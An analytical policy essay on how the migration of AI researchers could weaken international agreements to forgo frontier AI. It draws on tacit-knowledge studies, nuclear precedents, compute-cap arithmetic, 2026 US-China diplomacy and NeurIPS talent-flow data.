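# AI Researchers Who Move Between Countries and Agreements to Forgo Frontier AI

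## What a promise to forgo frontier AI covers, and where researchers fit in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. US companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them and compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Training these systems takes very large amounts of computing power. Some researchers and politicians want states to stop building them, or to stop beyond a certain point, because they fear that people will lose control of the systems or use them for attacks. A forgoing state is one that has promised not to develop frontier AI, and a frontier state is one where that development continues. The restraint line separates the AI development that an agreement allows a state to pursue from the development the state promises to forgo.

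A promise to forgo frontier AI mostly covers machines, but the people who build them can change jobs or move between countries, whether for a better offer or to look after their parents. A state could keep every commitment about data centres while its citizens went on learning, at home or in another country's laboratories, how to build frontier AI. How far does that weaken the promise, and could controls on people repair it without doing more harm than good?

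### What the promise would forbid

The simplest version of the promise is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers write this number as a power of ten, such as 10^26. The state promises that nobody on its territory will train a model with more operations than the cap. Inspectors may be able to check this, because a training run near the frontier occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

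A state could instead forbid particular training runs whatever their size, such as runs meant to produce a system that can do AI research by itself. That is harder to check, because an inspector has to know what a run is for, and a forbidden run can use the same amount of electricity as a permitted one.

The widest version of the promise forbids research, such as work on more efficient training methods, even if it uses only a few chips. Only a research ban could make learning itself a breach. Under a compute cap, a researcher can know fully how to train a frontier model and teach others to do it without the state breaking its promise.

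### What a state would need in order to break it

The ingredients of frontier AI are chips, electricity, data, model weights, published methods and people. A government can see some of these move much more easily than others.

Chips are the easiest to count, since few firms make the advanced ones and governments can license their sale. Licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released in November show how detailed the count can be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, and that none had shipped as of that month. But Chinese developers could also rent time on restricted chips in data centres outside China, and the department issued a rule against this only on 16 November. A state that had promised to forgo frontier AI could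 rent chips abroad in the same way, and a cap covering only chips on its own territory would miss those chips, even leaving aside the question of researchers.

Power stations and grid connections take years to build and are hard to hide. Much of the training text is on the public internet, but the material that laboratories pay experts to write is not.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the necessary chips can run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Someone who copied that file would have the finished model without having trained it, but they would not know from the file alone how to build the next one.

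Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If a laboratory finds a method that reaches the same test scores with half the operations, a compute cap set by treaty last year now permits a model that would then have needed twice the limit. So far, finding such methods has taken skilled people, so what a compute cap permits depends partly on researchers' work, even if the cap never mentions them.

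Published methods cross borders freely, without researchers having to move. Some of what papers leave out is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work or working beside those who do, and which is hard to convey in writing. For example, if a model's error rate suddenly jumps three weeks into a long training run, an engineer who has seen this before may guess within an hour whether to go back to an earlier saved copy, slow the rate of learning or look for a faulty chip. The paper published a year later might list the final settings but not explain how the engineer diagnosed the problem.

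Some unpublished knowledge isn't tacit, though, and the difference matters for any remedy. A laboratory's recipe for mixing its training data may be secret, but it could be written down in two pages. An employee could email it or a hacker could steal it, and stopping the employee at the airport would prevent neither. The movement of people matters most for tacit knowledge.

### Three routes across the line

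An engineer from a forgoing state who spends six years in a frontier laboratory abroad and then accepts a professorship at home is an example of route A. She is a returnee, someone who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in the country of origin. She has done nothing wrong, and neither has her state unless it later starts a forbidden run with her help. She gained her experience in the frontier state, so most of the possible controls are there: visa decisions, limits on what each laboratory employee can see, and agreements that employees sign on leaving. The frontier state could also make it easier for her to stay. The forgoing state's role is to have permitted work ready for her and to keep its chips under the cap, so that it lacks the hardware for a forbidden run that could use her experience.

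In Route B, a researcher from the forgoing state joins a project in a state that no agreement binds. The forgoing state may comply fully, and an inspector could search all its data centres and find nothing, while the capability grows in a third country. Controls in the frontier laboratories do little to prevent this if the researcher trained at home. The fitting remedy is to bring the third state into the agreement or, failing that, to keep chips from it. The forgoing state could also forbid its citizens to take such jobs, but it would then have to stop people who want to leave, and human-rights law protects the right to leave one's own country.

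On route C, a trained team stays in its home country, idle or on permitted work, and could quickly resume frontier AI work if the government changed its mind. Visa and exit rules don't affect this route because nobody crosses a border. The relevant measures are civilian work good enough to keep the team occupied for years and inspections that would catch a restart early.

How much the idle team matters depends on what else is missing. A state that decides to break its promise can hire people and buy chips at the same time, so the slowest ingredient sets the delay. If the chips would take three years to obtain and a team one year to assemble, a team on standby saves next to nothing. If the chips are already humming away in permitted data centres, the people may be the only thing the state has to wait for. (How much computing power limits what a researcher can do is a matter of arithmetic as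 well as theory.)

The remedies can also work against each other. If a frontier state shuts its laboratories to foreign researchers, it closes route A, but some of the people it turns away will stay at home (route C) or look for work in a third country (route B). If a forgoing state bans its researchers from leaving, it closes route B but enlarges the team at home, which is the concern on route C. A control that looks effective on its own route may have moved the problem to another, so any assessment of it has to include where the researchers went instead.

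### Where the talks stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no published agreement requires any state to forgo frontier AI. The United States and China, the two states whose promises would matter most, have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents.

According to Fudan University, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The official dialogue then stalled for two years, until Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to restart it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao,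 2026) calls that decision significant and overdue.

Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the new dialogue, which is part of the trade talks. Their teams held a first session during consultations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi's state visit to Washington followed directly. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards, and the two texts nearly match. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, instead of "AI". Neither passage limits what either state may train.

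In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He had earlier mentioned protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two states could cooperate on all of this while still developing AI as fast as they can. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) likewise notes of the speech that the dialogue comes without any commitment to slow development.

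The closest thing to a restraint came from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a rule about using AI, and it is thin so far. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. AsiaOne mentions no separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, so it is unclear from that account whether the November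 round took place.

Trump has spoken both for and against regulating AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, citing Fox News, reports him saying that he and Xi both want regulations. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November he talked of joint safeguards but also said "Whoever wins SI wins". According to VOA, he has also declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. These remarks offer little evidence of movement toward a training cap.

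The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Infobae's *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami* (2026) reports that the summit's theme is growth through deregulation, energy abundance and innovation. The unfinished business from Shenzhen is mostly about tariffs. American politics could change the position later. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, though one member's demand is far from a treaty.

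Diplomacy among more countries has moved no faster, even on the narrower question of autonomous weapons. When United Nations talks on these weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November, scores of countries gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The United States restricts the chips that China can buy, but China has not agreed to do without them. Bessent says that Chinese firms are placing few orders for the best chip on offer because China is building its own. Neither Bessent nor the Chinese ministries have named researchers as a subject for the dialogue. Brookings lists several matters for the two sides to settle, including open-source models and chip controls, but not the movement of researchers. The omission is a little odd, given that CNA's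 *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) describes the rivalry as increasingly a fight over researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs.

### What kinds of evidence there are

No state has promised to forgo frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of how researchers who move between countries would affect such a promise. A Chinese engineer who leaves California for Beijing today is moving between two countries that are building frontier AI. The evidence has to come from related cases.

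Theory and some arithmetic about compute can put rough bounds on what one trained person adds when chips stay scarce. Headcounts and career records show how many researchers move and in which direction, but not what they took with them. Most of these datasets count anyone whose first degree is from a university in China as "Chinese-origin", a proxy that doesn't establish citizenship and isn't evidence of loyalty. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from natural experiments, in which a law or a political upheaval moved scientists for reasons unrelated to their research. Economists could then compare the fields that gained or lost people with those that didn't.

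Nuclear weapons offer the closest precedent for a promise to forgo a technology. The cases of émigrés who joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, and of scientists who later took weapons knowledge to other states can show whether individuals affected the outcome or only its timing. Audits of redirection programmes, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian work so that they would not sell their skills, are relevant to route C. The record of killing and coercing nuclear scientists shows how violence against individuals affected their programmes. The cases are few, and governments have kept many of the relevant files closed.

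Licensing and border records show how often governments use controls on people and who bears the burden. They include visa refusals, exit bans (state orders that stop a person from leaving) and decisions on deemed exports (under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country). They rarely show what a refusal prevented. Labour economists have studied noncompetes, contract terms that bar an employee from joining a rival for a set period, and their work can show whether such restrictions slow the spread of knowledge or only hold back the careers of the people who have it. Trade-secret lawsuits record what departing employees allegedly took, but only when an employer noticed and sued. The draft agreements on AI show whether the people who want states to promise to forgo frontier AI have planned for researchers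 at all.

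## What a researcher carries in theory, and what computing power still limits

An engineer who goes home after six years in a frontier laboratory takes her memory and working habits with her, but not the laboratory's chips. How much this weakens a promise to forgo frontier AI depends on how much of the capability was in her head. Sociologists of science have argued for fifty years that people carry much of a technical capability in their heads, though they studied lasers, crystals and bombs rather than AI.

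### Why laboratories could not copy a laser from paper

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, partly for political reasons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to Polanyi's fear that states such as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had endangered the freedom of science. If the most important part of a scientist's skill existed only in the scientist, no ministry could own it or plan its use. People now use the same idea to argue for controls on scientists, although Polanyi introduced it partly to defend scientific freedom.

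The best-known evidence is about a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that were trying to copy it, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The equipment was affordable, at between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one working, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory.

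Part of the trouble was that the builders of working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. An American laboratory made its electrodes from aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly well.

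The teacher's own experience also mattered. Course notes headed *Collins* quote his 1985 book *Changing Order*, in which he reports that no scientist succeeded with help from a go-between who had not built a laser. This suggests that a returning AI researcher who trained models herself would help a home team more than one who managed people who did.

The laser study supports controls on migration less strongly than it may appear to. Only four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period, and the rest happened through visits and phone calls. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. Because the parts were cheap, the study can't show how much skill would help a team that lacks the equipment.

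A later case shows how ordinary the missing knowledge can be. For about twenty years, nobody outside Moscow could repeat a Russian team's measurement of how slowly a sapphire crystal stops vibrating. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow group managed it in June 1999, after visiting Moscow and twice hosting a Russian physicist in their laboratory for a week. They had learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread, use a rougher vacuum in trial runs, and keep making tiny changes for days before believing a result.

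All of that could go in an email once somebody noticed that it mattered. Collins sorts tacit knowledge into five kinds, from tricks people hide to skills nobody can put into words. He thinks none of the last kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow. Much of an AI engineer's skill may likewise be tacit only until somebody writes it down, after which it can leak as easily as a data recipe.

### Whether the world could forget how to build a weapon

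MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) went further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They proposed that if weapons design stopped and the old designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A state that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to go through something like the original invention, even if it still had the textbooks.

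In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi draw partly on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American weapons design laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one.

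He also describes how Livermore's first two bomb tests failed, although its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had put on paper. These failures don't show that Livermore's designers would have failed to copy a Los Alamos bomb, because they had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs and materials. The Soviet and British efforts to copy one are a better test, and they belong with the cases of scientists who carried weapons knowledge abroad.

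The uninvention argument holds only if design work stops everywhere. If even one state keeps building frontier AI, its laboratories will train new people every year, including some from forgoing states. The argument therefore fits a joint promise by all the leading states much better than a promise by one state alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly.

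Dennis makes a more modest claim, which seems the right one to apply to AI. He thinks a programme without tacit knowledge probably won't stop, but it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The skill's advantage also shrinks with time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it.

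### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few able physicists with no weapons experience could design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. American analysts were then worried about which country would get the bomb next, which they called the Nth country problem.

Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and Robert Selden joined them a year later. Under the rules described in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists had to avoid all classified material and put every technical question in writing to a committee, which played the part of their imaginary country's support staff. The questions had to be in writing because even an experienced weapons designer's facial expression might have given them information.

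They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. A uranium gun bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would have been quicker to design, but they found implosion more interesting. The design took three person-years of work over two and a half years. Nobody built the device, but Livermore tested the design by calculation in April 1967. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Dobson recalled hearing afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

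Frank's report includes a critique by two Livermore staff physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The three newcomers couldn't use the laboratory's own computer codes, and the Nuclear Museum quotes Eby and Germain as saying that those codes disagreed with the newcomers' calculations. Censors have removed so much of the report that it is hard to tell how serious the disagreement was.

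The experiment also left out most of what makes a bomb hard to build. Under one rule, the physicists had to assume that workers could make any material into any shape, so they never had to obtain plutonium or machine it, jobs that require practical skill. According to an appendix on costs, plutonium production was the main expense. A typical estimate for the plant, including a 200-megawatt reactor, was $60 million, and running it would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The three physicists also had Livermore's computers, and James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

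The result doesn't really contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had allowed for the possibility of a crude device. It suggests that good newcomers can work out a basic design from the open literature, and that getting the material is then the bigger barrier. In frontier AI, chips take the place of plutonium. But unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the compute needed for a given AI capability may well fall by two-thirds every year.

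### What AI papers leave out

There are four kinds of knowledge that a frontier researcher seems most likely to take home and that seem least likely to appear in a paper. The table's figures for how long each kind stays useful are guesses based on how often laboratories change what that knowledge covers.

| What she knows | Why papers omit it | What makes it stale | Useful life (a guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
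| Data mixtures: how much code, mathematics, web text and model-written text to use, and in what order | Rivals could copy it from two pages | New data sources and new training stages | 6–12 months |
| Training settings, such as how fast the model should learn at each stage | They have commercial value and often suit only one laboratory's software | A new model design or a new chip | 6–18 months |
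| Failed experiments | Neither companies nor journals gain much by publishing them | Ideas that failed on a small model may work on a large one | 1–3 years |
| Repairs to large runs | Engineers fix the fault and move on, often without knowing how they spotted it | New hardware, though the habit of diagnosis lasts | 3–5 years |

Knowledge of failed experiments may be the most useful of these to a state under a compute cap. A rich laboratory can try twenty ideas and discard nineteen, but a team with few chips gains a lot from someone who can tell it which ideas have already failed.

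Skill at repairing large training runs probably lasts longest, but an engineer who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together has little use for it in a country where the largest legal run needs a fraction of that number. She becomes much more valuable if the government breaks its promise and starts a large run.

### How much a returnee adds under a cap

Effective compute is a way to put hardware and know-how on one scale:

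effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the frontier state trains its best model with 10^27 operations, and an agreement caps the forgoing state at 3 × 10^25, about 33 times less. The forgoing state's methods are also twelve months behind. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, this lag reduces its effective compute by another factor of three, so its best model has 33 × 3, or about 100, times less effective compute than the frontier state's.

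Now a researcher comes home with everything the frontier laboratory has learned in those twelve months. Suppose, generously, that she remembers all of it and her new colleagues adopt it at once. She brings a single threefold gain, and the gap falls from 100 to about 33. What remains is entirely chips. Ten more returnees from the same laboratory would hardly change it, because the methods have already arrived. (A returnee next year could bring next year's methods, which is a reason to look at the flow of people over time.)

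General progress in methods erodes the cap on computing power more than a returning researcher does. If the cap stays fixed and the methods available to the forgoing state improve threefold a year, the state closes a hundredfold gap with today's frontier in log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, it takes about 2.6 years. A researcher who brings twelve months of progress with her moves either date forward by twelve months. The frontier state will have advanced further by then, but that does little to reduce the risk if the agreement exists because today's frontier models are already too dangerous.

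The result depends heavily on the yearly rate, and estimates of that rate are rough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an analysis of hundreds of language models that found a gain of more than 10,000 times in ten years, or at least 2.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher figures. It uses a family of models from one developer to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms. The estimated gain is 5 times a year (95% interval 2 to 10) using Meta's first LLaMA models and 4 times (1 to 10) using LLaMA 2. A second measure in the study, of the quality of the algorithms themselves, gives 8 times and 4 times, respectively.

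Threefold and sixfold are therefore reasonable working values, but the interval for LLaMA 2 is wide enough to be a problem for anyone drafting a treaty. The state reaches today's frontier in two years at tenfold a year, in more than six years at twofold, and never at a rate of one, which means no improvement.

### Whether better methods work with less compute

The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a method which triples efficiency in the frontier laboratory also triples it under the cap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption and reports lacking the data to test it.

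*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most past gains from better algorithms depended on scale. Two changes account for 88% of the gains it reconstructs at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale and under its own assumptions about extrapolation. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a new rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. Both helped large training runs more than small ones, so the paper concludes that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

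*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar view by testing known improvements on a small model. The ones the researchers had classed as dependent on compute did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale. The compute-dependent improvements all changed the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other.

If this pattern continues, the returnee's year of methods will produce less than a threefold gain at home, and the cap will last longer than the simple arithmetic suggests. But a cap of 3 × 10^25 operations is about the size of the largest training runs of 2023, so a state at that cap would already have the gains in that 88%. How long the cap lasts therefore depends on whether the methods discovered since 2023 need still larger runs to produce their gains, and neither study settles this. Both of the big changes also appeared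 in public papers, so nobody had to move country to pass them on.

### Knowledge that travels without people

That last point is part of a broader objection that most of what a returnee knows would reach her country anyway. Laboratories publish papers, and some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its ability at a fraction of the cost. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) says that AI capabilities "spread like wildfire" and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In 2026 the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

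If the home team's methods were also only four months behind, the returnee would bring four months of progress instead of twelve. That is a gain of about 1.4 times if methods improve threefold a year, or about 1.8 times if they improve sixfold, which would hardly justify a dispute over her visa.

But a four-month lag in test scores isn't the same as a four-month lag in know-how. Abiri's figures don't separate the effect of published papers from that of distillation, domestic research or returnees. A team that distils a rival's model can get good scores without learning how to train such a model from scratch, but it needs a stronger model to copy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because distillation obscures the relation between what a model can do and the compute in its final training run. Distillation also weakens a treaty cap that counts the operations in the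 student model's training run but not those used to train its teacher.

A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that an article shows you have done the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins found one later article that was unusually complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Even so, an American university team began by telephoning the authors, and after the call the team decided to make the electrodes out of graphite instead of aluminium.

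The objection is strongest for finished capabilities and for big ideas that fit in a paper, and weaker for knowledge of failed experiments and repairs. It also affects what a frontier state should control first. The state gains little by stopping one engineer from going home if it lets its laboratories release their weights and sell foreign developers unlimited access to their best models.

### When AI systems do part of the research

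AI systems now do some AI research work, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for faults. Some of the know-how that engineers used to carry in their heads may end up in models, much as the skill of PCR technicians ended up in a machine. A laboratory could train a model on its records of failed experiments and repaired training runs. Anyone who copied that model's weights would get part of the engineers' experience without hiring them, so theft of weights would then be a bigger worry than emigration.

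It is hard to say how far AI systems have replaced researchers' judgement. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were sure that their codes hadn't replaced human judgement, and AI researchers might say the same. But designers have an obvious interest in saying so, and codes that simulate an explosion are very different from a system that proposes the next experiment and runs it.

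Automated researchers need chips to run on, and so do their experiments, so a state with few chips can't run many of them. But a cap on training compute doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model a state may run. A forgoing state could download an open-weight model, set thousands of copies to work on more efficient training methods, and keep its promise as long as each test run stayed under the cap. Automated research would also speed up the general progress that erodes the cap. If the yearly gain rose from sixfold to twelvefold, the hundredfold gap in the example would close in less than two years, even if no researcher ever changed countries.

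## Headcounts and career records of AI researchers

What engineers learn in foreign laboratories affects an agreement only if such engineers go home. Several groups have tried to count those who do. In one study, a tenth of the researchers had gone back to China, while in another, 70% had ended up there. Both figures can be right because the studies started with different people. Nearly all of this work is about China and the United States, which are both still building frontier AI.

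### Where the authors of leading papers studied and work

The standard counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepted about one submission in four in 2022. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, made the first count from a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 conference. It recorded where they earned their first degrees, attended graduate school and worked. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for the 2022 conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

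All three editions use the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for country of origin, because people list their degrees online but rarely their citizenship. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from Michigan therefore counts as American.

The 2019 figures in the table are from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The later figures are Carnegie's, as reported by the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 in *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*.

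| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| China-educated authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| China-educated authors working in the United States | 56% | 32% | 21% |

The conference grew so fast that the number of China-educated authors working in the United States rose even as the American share in the last row fell. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the size of Carnegie's 2022 sample as 3,153 of 9,617 authors. If the sampled authors are typical of the rest, the number in the United States more than doubled, from about 1,400 in the 2022 count to about 3,100 in the 2025 count. The American share fell because the number working in China grew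 even faster.

Trends are reliable only within one set of figures. MacroPolo's own edition for 2022 put 42% of authors in the United States, while Carnegie puts 46% there for the same year. The gap matters more for the share of US-based researchers who took their first degree in China. *归国者*, an article on returnees in Singapore's Business Times, cites the older figure of about 38%. Carnegie's counts give about 32% for 2022 and 36% for 2025. Comparing the older 38% with Carnegie's 36% would therefore suggest a fall, although Carnegie found a rise of four percentage points.

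China is unusual in keeping so many of its own graduates while also sending so many abroad. South Korea keeps 77% of its leading researchers. India keeps only 10%, according to the Hindustan Times, which counts 411 India-educated authors in the 2025 sample. About nine in ten of India's leading researchers would already be abroad if the country promised to forgo frontier AI.

### What "30 to one" compares

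In October 2026 the New York Times reported a ratio of 30 to one for the movement of AI researchers between China and the United States. Singapore's Straits Times ran a version titled *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), which reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes one researcher making "the reverse move". A reader could easily conclude that 30 Chinese researchers move to the United States for every one who returns.

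The ratio comes from Carnegie's NeurIPS count and does not measure return migration. In 2022, there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. "Origin" again means the country where a researcher earned their first degree, so a Tsinghua University graduate who moves back to Beijing from California leaves the first group without joining the second.

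Carnegie's 2025 sample includes 5,903 people with a first degree from China, and 21.2% of them, or about 1,250, work in the United States. At a ratio of 30 to one, that implies about 42 people with American first degrees who work in China. Some of those 42 may be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then returned home. For 2022, the same arithmetic gives about 460 people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States and just ten with American first degrees working in China. If the sample had included five more people in the second group, the 2022 ratio would have been 31 to one, so the apparent drop from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of any change.

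Carnegie's "brain gain" figures also need care, because they include people who moved in earlier years. Carnegie credits the United States with a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025", made up of 2,300 arrivals and 155 departures. But the 2,300 are everyone in the sample who works in the United States and took a first degree elsewhere, including people who arrived decades ago. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*, a Vietnamese summary of the Times article, notes that the data do not show when anyone moved. This total can be large even when few new researchers are arriving. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, could therefore report from Stanford University's AI Index that the flow of experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle, in the same year that Carnegie reported a large gain.

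### Who works in the frontier laboratories

Conference papers are a poor guide to the staff of frontier laboratories, who publish less than academics do. The Hindustan Times notes that Carnegie's sample overrepresents academics relative to people in industry and depends on authors who keep detailed profiles online. The only sources on the laboratories' own staff are contributor lists, announcements and leaks.

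In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named the first 11 researchers he had hired for the company's new Superintelligence Lab. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. Half the people on a leaked list of the lab's original staff came from China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report cites The Economist's finding that 15% of the people credited with work on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, held at least one degree from a Chinese university. Five of the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were of Chinese descent, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

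These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared directly. Greg Yang, one of the xAI founders, comes from Hunan province and studied at Harvard, so he would be included in a count by birth or descent but probably not in a count by Chinese degree. Descent is the least useful of these measures because it doesn't show where people trained or where they might want to live.

The GPT-5 figure is the most informative because it covers the contributors to a whole model rather than a few famous recruits. It is less than half the 36% that Carnegie's data imply for US-based conference authors, even though it counts people with any Chinese degree and Carnegie counts only those whose first degree is Chinese. Conference data may therefore overstate the share of Chinese-educated people in at least one leading laboratory. Meta's lists suggest that the laboratories differ considerably.

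### A hundred researchers, six years later

A single headcount can't show which researchers later return home, so Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on MacroPolo's first sample. Of its 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were doing research at US institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Most of those who stayed had settled into long-term careers, 41 at companies and 40 as professors.

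Ten out of 100 in six years is about 1.7% a year. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 5% to 17% over the six years, or about 1% to 3% a year. The study also misses anyone who went to China and came back during that period.

Even so, a return rate of 1.7% a year would add few researchers to those already in China. Carnegie's 2025 sample includes about 1,250 China-educated authors who work in America, so about 21 of them would return in a year. The same sample includes about 4,050 China-educated authors who already work in China. A year's returnees would increase that group by about 0.5%, and even five times as many would increase it by less than 3%. If China ever promised to forgo frontier AI, a government worried about its skilled people would have to think mostly about those who already live there (route C), and much less about those who might return.

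### Why the old rate may no longer hold

A low average rate of return to China over the six years after 2019 could hide a rate that was rising by the end. The pandemic closed borders, and Sheehan and Zhuang report that daily flights between the United States and China were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025. Chinese researchers in the United States also had less reason to return early in the period. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan said that five or ten years ago, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that by 2025 there were "lots of opportunities" in China.

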